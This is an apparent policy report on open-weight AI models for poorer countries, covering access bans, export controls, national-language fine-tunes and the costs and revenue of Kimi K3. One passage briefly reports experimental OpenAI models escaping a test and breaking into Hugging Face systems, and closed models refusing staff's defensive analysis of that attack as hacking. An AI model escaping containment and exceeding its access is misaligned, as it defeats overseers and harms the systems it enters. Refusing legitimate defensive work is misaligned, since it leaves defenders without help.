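The privacy of a downloaded model also has a drawback. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. A health ministry may have good reason to refuse that, but if it runs its own copy of a downloaded model, it also has to investigate misuse itself.

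Users can also lose access to part of a service. Anthropic's new filter refuses more harmless coding requests than the old one did. A stronger example comes from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company that signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards classified the work as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, instead. A hospital under attack could face the same refusal even if it had paid for its subscription.

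Models that can be downloaded are usually less capable than the best closed models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 when the US lifted its controls. Opus 4.8 is weaker than Fable 5, and Anthropic sends it the requests that Fable 5 blocks.

A rough calculation shows when permanent access is worth using a weaker model. Count a day with the best model as one unit of benefit. An agency that depends wholly on a hosted model and loses it for 18 days gets 347 units in the year, or 95% of the maximum. Suppose a downloaded model is worth 65% as much, which is the middle of Krishnan's range, although he was discussing code testing rather than overall value. An agency that uses only the downloaded model gets 65%. One that uses the hosted model and keeps the downloaded one as a backup gets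 (347 + 0.65 × 18)/365, or about 98%. If the ban became permanent, the agency with a backup would fall to 65% and the agency without one would fall to zero.

The calculation leaves out the price of each service, the work of keeping a spare system ready and the harm when a hospital's software stops without warning. It still suggests that downloaded weights are most valuable as insurance against a long ban or the threat of one, and that a country that can afford a hosted service has little reason to give it up. A country that can't afford the service, or that the supplier refuses to serve, would otherwise have nothing, so even the 65% is a large gain.

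### The next version

The insurance that downloaded weights provide loses value as other models improve. A model that a ministry downloaded in 2026 will work the same way in 2030, but the criminals who attack the ministry will probably have something newer. Recipients need a series of releases, and no developer is obliged to provide one.

A developer can stop releasing open models without revoking earlier ones, and it needs no government order or public explanation to do so. A ministry that built its tools on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models keeps those tools, but it must become an API customer to use Qwen 3 Max, which Alibaba has kept closed. Governments may also limit releases. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, sees growing concern that tighter controls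 in both the US and China could reshape global access to frontier AI.

The US can also slow the series down from outside. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely.

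That would affect recipients only modestly at first. If a developer publishes a model every six months, its latest release is on average three months old. With a year between releases, the average rises to six months and the maximum to twelve. The larger danger is that the best closed models keep improving at their old pace, so each open release starts further behind them.

Recipients can partly protect themselves by switching between developers, since they need only one good laboratory to keep publishing. But most of the leading laboratories are Chinese, so the same chip rule or decisions in Beijing could hold back several of them at once. A country that had avoided depending on Moonshot could then find that its alternatives had slowed down too.

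### Whether a treaty could make hosted access reliable

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* points out that countries with good open models may still want the best closed ones for a few special purposes. After the June order, some Canadians called for middle powers to guarantee their access to foreign frontier models, Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. If a treaty could guarantee that access, it would matter less that nobody can revoke open weights.

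A notice period is the mildest version. The June order came with no notice, and Yoo reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked for earlier access to US government information before similar actions. Thirty days' warning would let a hospital move to another model. But a government that believes attackers are using a model will not want to leave it running for another month, and would surely insist on an exception for emergencies.

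Checking users in advance might work better. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell who was foreign, and Lutnick's later letter partly solved this by listing approved organisations. A treaty could set up a similar list beforehand, including hospitals and power companies from member states, and require evidence and a hearing before anyone removed an organisation. Lutnick kept the power to change his list at any time. The treaty would have to take that power away, which would be a large concession for a country that supplies the technology.

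US law is unsettled on whether remote access counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department held in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The June order treated API access as an export. A customer of Anthropic has sued to overturn the order, while a bill in Congress would give the department clear authority over remote access. A ruling against the order could make foreign customers' access more secure without a treaty, but Congress could undo that protection.

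An escrow arrangement would go further by having a neutral body hold a copy of the weights and run them for members if the supplier cut them off for a reason the treaty did not allow. The technical part is manageable, because the weights are a file that the body could keep on secure machines. But sending the file abroad may need an export licence, and the body would need enough hardware to serve whole countries at short notice. A thief would also have one more place to steal the weights from. The US is least likely to agree to escrow for models like Mythos 5, the ones foreign governments most want guaranteed access to.

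That leaves buying from several suppliers, which needs no treaty but works only if the suppliers can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year. Both would be cut off in the same year about once in 400 years if the causes are unrelated, but the chance may be close to 5% a year if one government can stop both. In June 2026 OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request, so a customer of both companies would not have been much better off.

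Real diversity therefore requires suppliers under different governments, and a group of middle powers could pool its purchases to support one such supplier. Stanford FSI warns that such groups are hard to hold together and that Washington could respond by offering their members separate deals. The Indian lawyer Nikhil Narendran, whom Gupta quotes, wants "allied-tier treatment" for India. That might well make India's access more predictable, but it would not help countries outside the alliance, including most of the poorest.

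Abdillahi's history of an earlier dispute over encryption suggests what might help them. In the 1990s the US treated strong encryption as a weapon, and American companies sold weakened products abroad. In her account, the controls gave way because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together and businesses wanted to sell. African states had no part in the settlement but benefited from it later. Downloadable models could put similar pressure on American suppliers today. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control may give the US more leverage for a while but could also push allies to depend on it less.

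This pressure works best against a government that cuts off access to get its way in some other dispute, because the threat is weaker when its targets have alternatives. Losing customers won't deter a government that really wants to contain a dangerous ability. It might still have to give up if a free model has the same ability, as Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 did for the flaws in Amazon's report. Foreign users would then keep their access, but so would the people the order was meant to stop.

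## National-language and public-service models built on open weights

Open weights are most useful to a country that can improve them, especially in its own languages. The governments of Singapore and Nigeria, a Latin American project led from Chile, and a Kenyan health charity have each taken a foreign open-weight model and trained it further on local material. These projects show fairly well what a free release provides and what the recipient has to add.

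### Four projects and who paid for them

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) comes from the national programme AI Singapore. Nigeria's communications ministry launched N-ATLaS in September 2025 with a local company, Awarri Technologies. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT. UlizaLlama, or "AskLlama", belongs to Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that answers pregnant women's questions by text message.

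| Project | Base model | Main backers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B | Singapore's National Research Foundation | New version in May |
| N-ATLaS | Meta's Llama 3 8B | Nigeria's federal government, with Awarri | First version, free for projects with up to 1,000 users |
| Latam-GPT | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | CENIA and the regional development bank CAF | Weights public since June |
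| UlizaLlama | Meta's Llama 3 | Google's charity and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) | Supports a text-message service for mothers |

Latam-GPT's funding is small by the industry's standards. The model cost $550,000, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, though this probably leaves out most of the time that some 60 partner institutions contributed. In October 2026 Microsoft promised another $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud, where the model already ran, as TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports. CENIA had planned to run later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile, due in the first half of 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, but the project still rents computers from the American company, despite its aim of making the region less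 dependent on foreign technology.

AI Singapore switched SEA-LION from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It could do this because it had its own regional data and tests, which work with any base model.

### How AI Singapore adapts a model

AI Singapore documents its work in more detail than most, so SEA-LION is a good example of the procedure. The team begins by choosing a base model, which for version 4 was Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in 119 languages and dialects. A base model already trained on some Thai needs less extra training in it. *Continued Pretraining*, a guide from the chipmaker AMD, recommends a large base model where the budget allows, because larger models absorb new material with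 less loss of what they learned before.

A model reads text through a tokenizer, which splits it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains few Burmese tokens, the tokenizer has to split Burmese into very small fragments. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Burmese, processing it in Burmese takes roughly three times as much computation. A team can add Burmese tokens to the vocabulary, but the model then needs to be trained on a good deal of text to learn them. AI Singapore skipped this step and kept Qwen's tokenizer.

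The team then continues the base model's original training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, but on regional text. Version 4 got another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of what Alibaba had used. Hardware figures exist for an older version that started from Llama. According to AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*, this training covered 200 billion tokens and took 64 Nvidia H200 chips for 200 hours, then 128 H100 chips for 495 hours:

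(64 × 200) + (128 × 495) = 76,160 chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, Singapore's extra training would have cost about $230,000. Meta used 39.3 million chip-hours to train the Llama 3.1 family, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Singapore needed only the middle of the family's three sizes. Even if that model took a tenth of the total, the extra training added only about 2% to the chip-hours Meta had spent on it.

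Continued training can also damage a model. AMD's engineers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 70% Finnish and contained no mathematics, and the model became much worse at mathematics. Teams therefore usually mix in training data for the skills they want to keep.

After this stage the model is good at continuing a text but not yet at answering a question. AI Singapore fine-tuned version 4 on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*. For version 4.5 it used a shorter procedure, which its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes as distillation and merging only. Merging combines the weights of separately trained versions, often by averaging them. In distillation, a large "teacher" model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training pushes the smaller model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This teaches the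 smaller model more than the right answer alone would, because it also learns which other tokens would have been nearly as good. The teacher was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Singapore now relies on Alibaba for the teacher as well as the base.

Linguists and native speakers on the team filtered English test questions, translated them and adapted them to sound natural. A correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure. AI Singapore ran each evaluation eight times and averaged the results.

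Deployment depends mostly on memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre chip. Latam-GPT, with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several chips. Engineers can round each parameter to half a byte, which shrinks a 32-billion-parameter model to about 16 gigabytes. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT* reports an average performance loss of under 0.3% from this rounding, and the compressed model can run on a laptop.

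AI Singapore warns that it has not aligned version 4.5 for safety and that developers should do their own safety training. This is hard for a small ministry, particularly in languages where model safeguards already tend to be weaker.

### What the extra training changed

Nigeria's team took a cheaper route by going straight to fine-tuning, using about 392 million tokens, roughly 1/250 of the text used in continued training for SEA-LION's version 4. The independent evaluation *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) compared the resulting model, N-ATLaS, with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own question-answering version of Llama 3 8B, on seven kinds of task. The average score rose from 24.4 with Meta's version to 38.4 with N-ATLaS in Yoruba, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo and from 28.9 to 44.1 in Hausa. When the evaluators put a few worked examples in the prompt, N-ATLaS reached 54.6 in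 Hausa.

Some of this gain probably has little to do with language. The English score rose too, from 54.8 to 62.8. On an English reading test with four possible answers per question, Llama got 30.8% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while N-ATLaS got 68.4%. Llama surely reads English better than that, so the test's format probably lowered its score.

Translation gives cleaner evidence. On a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the output matches a reference translation, the English-to-Hausa score rose from 26.0 with Llama to 49.6 with N-ATLaS. Llama sometimes repeated one phrase, whereas N-ATLaS produced readable Hausa. N-ATLaS still made serious mistakes. It translated part of a Yoruba sentence about sending emails and getting friendly replies as "they confirmed that I am not registered". The evaluators generously credited this translation with the core meaning, but a benefits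 office could not accept such an error.

In Awarri Technologies' own human evaluation, reported in *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the model averages 4.21 out of 5 in English but only 2.69 in Yoruba. The Hausa ratings deserve little weight because they come from only 140 evaluations and are oddly uneven, with a perfect 5.00 for usefulness but 1.11 for bias and fairness.

Latam-GPT had far more local text, about 230 billion words, but gained much less. CENIA published the weights without benchmark scores, so the language-model researcher vgaraujov ran his own tests. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares the model with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and two smaller, newer open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages.

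| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American facts (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Latin American culture (Trueque) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The 1.9-point lead over Llama on CHOCLO is small but unlikely to be chance, since the test has more than 100,000 questions. Trueque has only 500, so the 2.6-point lead there could easily be chance. The losses in general ability are much bigger. vgaraujov suspects that the continued training caused the model to lose some of Llama's knowledge, but he can't confirm this without an intermediate version that CENIA has not released. For most purposes, Gemma 4 would be a better choice for someone who wants a Spanish-speaking assistant.

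Llama already performed well in Spanish but could barely handle questions in Yoruba, which probably explains much of the difference between the two projects. Extra training helps most where the base model is weakest, so speakers of small languages have the most to gain from it, although their languages also have the least text to train on.

### How the adapted models compare with closed ones

Most published tests compare these models with other open ones. SEA-LION version 4 ranked first on its regional leaderboard, but only among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM*.

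Basque offers a more direct comparison. *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* describes a Llama model that was trained on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and entered in a public contest against other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. It came third, just behind those two and ahead of every other model of its size. That is impressive for so little text, but the two closed models are now several generations old.

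To create training data for Nigeria's model, Awarri used Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models to translate instructions into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and people then checked and cleaned samples. This made sense only because the closed systems already handled these languages better than Llama did. A small model trained on their translations will rarely outperform them. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* argues that a large company could also adapt its own models to a region at little extra cost.

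The best closed model will probably give better answers than an adapted open model in most languages, but a ministry may still have other good reasons to adapt an open one.

The clearest advantage of open-weight models is that they can run offline. Only about a quarter of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, according to CSIS's *An Open Door*. A nurse in a clinic with no connection can't use a hosted model, but she could use a compressed version of SEA-LION on a laptop.

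Control over data matters most for medical and legal records. Jacaranda Health designed UlizaLlama so that small organisations could run it on their own servers and keep sensitive information in-house. In practice, this control is often partial. Jacaranda chooses which model processes mothers' questions, but it runs its messaging service and data pipelines on Amazon's cloud servers.

Hosting an open-weight model may not save money, because a data-centre chip at the same assumed $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, whether it is busy or idle. A hospital network can spread that cost over thousands of questions a day, but an office with fifty a day would probably spend less on an API. Smaller models cost less to host because they run on cheaper machines and, according to estimates reported by CSIS, use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones.

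### What happened in public services

Jacaranda has the best evidence of use. Its service, PROMPTS, sends women reminders and advice by text message during pregnancy and after birth, and a helpdesk answers their questions. Women don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. PROMPTS has served three million mothers in Kenya, according to Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health*. A Jacaranda executive says in Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that the service costs about a dollar per user from start to finish. Grants pay for much of the service, and county governments share its running costs.

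Jacaranda ran the helpdesk before it had a language model. When the helpdesk began to get more than 1,000 messages a day, Jacaranda brought in a simpler AI program in 2019 to sort them by urgency and send pre-written replies, according to IDRC. It introduced UlizaLlama in 2024. Engineers built the model by training Llama 3 first in Swahili and then on more than a million health questions and answers. UlizaLlama can now respond to 70% of the 10,000 to 12,000 questions that arrive each day, according to AWS's *Jacaranda Health Case Study*, which Amazon published to promote its cloud services.

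That comes to between 7,000 and 8,400 questions a day. If a helpdesk worker can answer 150 a day, the model does the work of about 50 people, minus the time staff spend checking its replies. This is a large saving for a charity, and it gives staff more time for urgent cases, such as a woman who is bleeding.

It is much less clear whether the model has made mothers healthier. AI4D, which funds research on AI for development, credits PROMPTS with a 20% rise in attendance at prenatal check-ups, but it is promoting a project it supports, and the figure covers the whole service. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a randomised trial, which is a much stronger method, but the trial tested the reminders, the helpdesk and a feedback channel together. About 750,000 women had enrolled in PROMPTS at the time, a quarter of the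 later total, so the trial most likely took place before UlizaLlama existed. To measure what the model adds, researchers would have to compare mothers who get its answers with mothers who get the older pre-written ones.

Nigeria's and Chile's models have reached far fewer people. N-ATLaS had 259 downloads in a month, and the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face showed 891 in the summer of 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but Awarri and the ministry also cap free use of N-ATLaS at 1,000 active users per project. Anyone who wants more has to negotiate a commercial licence, the kind of bargaining that open release was supposed to remove. In March 2026, eHealth Africa and Jacaranda launched PROMPTS in the Nigerian state of Kano, in Hausa and English, with a target of 25,000 mothers (eHealth Africa, 2026). N-ATLaS, which supports Hausa, would have been an obvious candidate for the service,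 but its free licence would cover only 1,000 of them.

Latam-GPT's uses in education, health and public services were still plans in October 2026. CSIS describes promising uses in farming, such as crop monitoring and pest control, but mostly as potential. Many of these uses need models that analyse images rather than text.

Many AI health projects do well as pilots, but far fewer spread through a national health system, according to AI4D's *Getting to scale*. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg use interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why so much of what AI can do goes unused in poorer countries. They point to scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, and look for ways to fit AI into people's existing routines. PROMPTS fits this account well because Jacaranda had a helpdesk, agreements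 with counties and hundreds of thousands of users before it had a language model. The N-ATLaS and Latam-GPT projects started with a model and still need a service to put it in.

### How much the open weights contributed

The foreign developer did almost all of the computing behind these models. Latam-GPT's extra training used 300 billion tokens, about 2% of the 15 trillion that Meta had used, and Nigeria's share was far smaller. None of the four teams had to pay for the original training. Without open weights, Nigeria would almost certainly have had no model of its own to release, and Latin America could not have built anything close to a 70-billion-parameter model for $550,000.

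The skills that matter locally came mostly from local work, using data that foreign laboratories were unlikely to seek out. Llama performed poorly in Yoruba until Awarri fine-tuned it. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) reports that thousands of Nigerians recorded their voices for the project's speech models. Llama's original training also did not include Jacaranda's million health questions. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes how Latam-GPT's partners collected court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

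The benefit to the public depended even more on staff and money. PROMPTS was already reaching mothers with pre-written replies, so the open model's contribution was limited to faster, more flexible answers and lower labour costs as the service grew. A closed model could have provided much of that too, but open weights let Jacaranda train the model on its own records, choose where to run it and pass it on to others.

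The local contributions also last longer than the weights. vgaraujov argues in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that newer models overtake any set of weights within months, while good regional text and tests can improve every later model. Singapore's switch from Llama to Qwen is an example. A government or donor with half a million dollars to spend on a small language would probably do more good by paying people to write, record and check material in it, and publishing the results, than by training another model that will soon be outdated.

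## Kimi K3 and who pays for and profits from a free model

The national-language projects chose models that run on one chip or a few. The most capable open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are now far larger. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The weights are free to download, but somebody has to pay for the chips needed to run a model that size, and several kinds of company earn money from it.

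### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, so most of it is divided into blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or about 104 billion parameters, according to the model card on Dell's site, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

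Moonshot admits that K3 trails the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though not by much. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5, Fable 5 scored 70.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0. All three scored between 92 and 95 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap was wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, and some requests to Fable 5 were rerouted to a weaker model, which may have lowered its scores.

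The model card has no dedicated test of medical advice or of any African language, so a health ministry would learn little from it about its own use of K3. But Moonshot warns in its launch post that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is unclear, which a helpdesk for pregnant women would have to test for.

The licence is free and lets people use, change and sell the model, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to the model for others to build on needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

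A ministry that uses K3 to answer mothers' text messages is giving outputs to outsiders, so its use isn't internal. It still wouldn't need an agreement, because the hosting condition doesn't cover finished products that use the model for one built-in task. A state telecoms company that hosted K3 for a country's hospitals and start-ups to build on might well need an agreement. Small countries are likely to want that kind of shared hosting, since few of their institutions could use a large machine's full capacity alone, and any that needed an agreement would be back to negotiating for access.

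Moonshot also sells K3 through its own API for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while recently processed input costs $0.30 per million, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026). A successor, K3.1 Pro, arrived in October at $2 and $10. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that this is the same price as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes much more computing in the later stages of training. Its weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

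### What a health ministry would pay to run it

The first cost is memory, and the formula is simple:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 500 gigabytes of memory. Accelerators, the specialised chips that run these models, often have 80 gigabytes each, so it takes seven to hold the parameters. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing.

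K3 also stores most of its parameters at half a byte each. The formula gives 1,400 gigabytes, but the actual download is 1,560 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The difference probably comes from the compressed format's scaling factors and from parts of the model kept at higher precision. The weights alone would need 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Newer chips have more memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have more than 2,000 gigabytes in total, and Dell's site lists a server with B300s as compatible with K3. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency, because a large group of closely connected chips can serve many users at a lower cost per user. One server is therefore roughly the cheapest way to run K3 at a useful speed, but a company running it as a business would use 64 chips.

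Suppose a ministry leases one eight-chip server and keeps it in its own building. The prices here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change:

- rent at $6 per chip-hour: 8 × 6 × 730 hours = $35,040 a month;
- power and cooling at 20 kilowatts and $0.15 per kilowatt-hour: 20 × 730 × 0.15 = $2,190;
- three engineers at $2,500 each: $7,500.

The total is about $45,000 a month, and it is nearly the same whether the server is busy or idle.

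Suppose also that each question to the ministry's helpdesk uses 1,500 input tokens, including instructions and medical guidance, and 500 output tokens. The output figure is a low estimate, because K3 always generates some reasoning before it answers. At Moonshot's list price, a question costs 1.2 cents, or $6 per million tokens for this mix of input and output. The table compares the options at two levels of use.

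| | 10,000 questions a day (0.6 billion tokens a month) | 250,000 questions a day (15 billion tokens a month) |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on the ministry's server | $75 per million tokens, $45,000 a month | $3 per million, $45,000 a month |
| K3 from a hosting company | $6 per million, $3,600 a month | $6 per million, $90,000 a month |
| K3.1 Pro hosted, or the closed GPT-6.1 Sol | $4 per million, $2,400 a month | $4 per million, $60,000 a month |
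| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $8 per million, $4,800 a month | $8 per million, $120,000 a month |

The lower level of use is about what Jacaranda Health's helpdesk gets from mothers across Kenya. At that level, running the model on the ministry's own server costs more than 12 times as much as paying a host to run it. The server becomes cheaper than K3's list price at 125,000 questions a day, and cheaper than the newer $4 price at about 190,000.

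Even the high-use figure is optimistic, because it assumes that one server can process an average of 5,700 tokens a second, and more in the daytime, when most people write. If the ministry needed a second server, its cost would rise to about $5.50 per million tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol would be cheaper. With the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, rent alone would be $280,000 a month, and the ministry would need nearly 800,000 questions a day to justify that rent.

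So for most ministries, K3 is a service they buy from someone else. Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, makes the same point in *You cannot download a data centre* (2026). He thinks that most developing countries cannot afford to own the hardware but can still choose between models. A ministry with strict privacy rules might still pay for its own server, but a smaller model on a single chip, at an assumed rent of about $2,200 a month, would usually be a better way to keep records at home.

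Sadki also advises governments to measure the cost per successful task, which can reverse a ranking by token price. Suppose a helpdesk worker costs 10 cents per answer. If K3 costs 1.2 cents per answer and staff redo one answer in ten, the average cost is 2.2 cents. A small model that costs 0.4 cents but fails four times in ten comes to 4.4 cents. The ministry also has to notice the failures, which is hardest in languages that few of its engineers speak.

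### How prices compare with incomes

Dennis and colleagues gave the best-known affordability figures in January 2025. They took moderate API use to be one million input tokens and one million output tokens a month. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this cost $18, which they calculated as about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

The table shows what the same bundle costs in 2026. It uses the same GDP per head as Dennis and colleagues, so only the price changes.

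| One million tokens each way | Cost | Share in India | Share in Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | $18 | 9% | 17% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $18 | 9% | 17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | $12 | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | $24 | 12% | 23% |

K3 cost the same at release as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 18 months earlier. Buyers got a far better model for their $18, but it was no more affordable in July 2026 for someone who couldn't pay $18 in 2025. The October price is the first real reduction in the table, and customers could get it from either an open or a closed model.

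Doubleword, a hosting company, charges half its normal K3 price for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. This brings the bundle down to $9, or about 8.5% of monthly GDP per head in Ethiopia. The discount would suit a ministry translating leaflets or sorting old records, but a woman asking whether her bleeding is normal would need a faster answer.

The shares could be too low for some users. Ethiopia's currency has lost much of its dollar value since the government floated it in July 2024, and API prices are in dollars. If Amharic needs three times as many tokens as English, an Ethiopian working in Amharic would pay $54 for the same work at K3's launch price, about half of monthly GDP per head.

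In another way, the bundle exaggerates the problem, because few people with low incomes would use a million output tokens in a month. Asking a health service ten questions uses 20,000 tokens, which cost the service 12 cents. API prices matter most to the start-ups, clinics and charities that build services for poor people, while individuals are more likely to face the price of an app. Kimi has a free plan, and its cheapest paid plan costs $180 a year. That is 16% of the $1,145 that the World Bank set as the upper limit for a low-income country's average annual income, so most people in those countries would have to stay on the free plan.

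### Who earns from K3

Investors have probably paid for most of Moonshot's work so far. The company raised $3.9 billion between late 2025 and May 2026, from backers including the venture arm of the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned China Mobile, according to Forkast. Its sales were running at just over $100 million a year in early March 2026, as CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports. People who download Kimi for free benefit from investors' bet that the company will earn much more later.

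Giving the weights away has helped Moonshot attract that money. Its first model was closed and had few users, according to the technology blog Interconnected, and the company became known abroad only after it began publishing weights. But other companies could host the earlier models and keep all the revenue. Moonshot is trying to get a share through the $20 million condition in K3's licence.

By August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Reuters' sources cited in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. If the ministry's helpdesk bought K3 from a host that paid the full 30%, $1,080 of its $3,600 a month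 would go to Moonshot, leaving $2,520 for the host's chips, power, staff and profit.

This revenue also makes the hosted model easier to cut off. Interconnected explains that the US government might struggle in court to ban companies from using a file they had downloaded, but it has clearer powers over a contract with a Chinese company. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from this. If Kratsios is right, Anthropic bore part of the cost of the free model without agreeing to it.

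A ministry that can only afford to buy access to K3 from an American host could therefore lose it in a day, although it could get the same model back if it found a host elsewhere. Only a country that can pay for its own hardware can keep using its copy regardless of what the US government does.

Hosting companies earn the difference between the price of tokens and the cost of producing them. Wallstreetcn reports that more than ten were offering K3 by late August, and that many ran it on their own chips rather than passing requests on to Moonshot. Chip makers earn from every host. In the ministry example, hardware rent is 78% of the cost of running K3, and part of that rent pays for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has a clear interest in models that anyone can run. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post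 on X to share an open letter from 25 companies in favour of open models.

Companies that build products on an open model can earn money without owning hardware or training a model from scratch. Forkast reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming software, used the earlier Kimi K2.6 for its Composer 2.0. Cursor's customers pay for a tool that suits their work, and they may not know or care which model it uses. A Kenyan or Indian company could build a product for farming or medical advice in the same way, and much of the income would stay in the country. This is the most promising way for a recipient country to earn money from K3, but it depends on having customers who can pay.

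### Whether the value goes to hardware owners

*If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that weights are useless until someone supplies computing power, engineers and an interface, so only a small group with capital can deploy the largest models. A stronger version is that hardware owners will collect most of the value.

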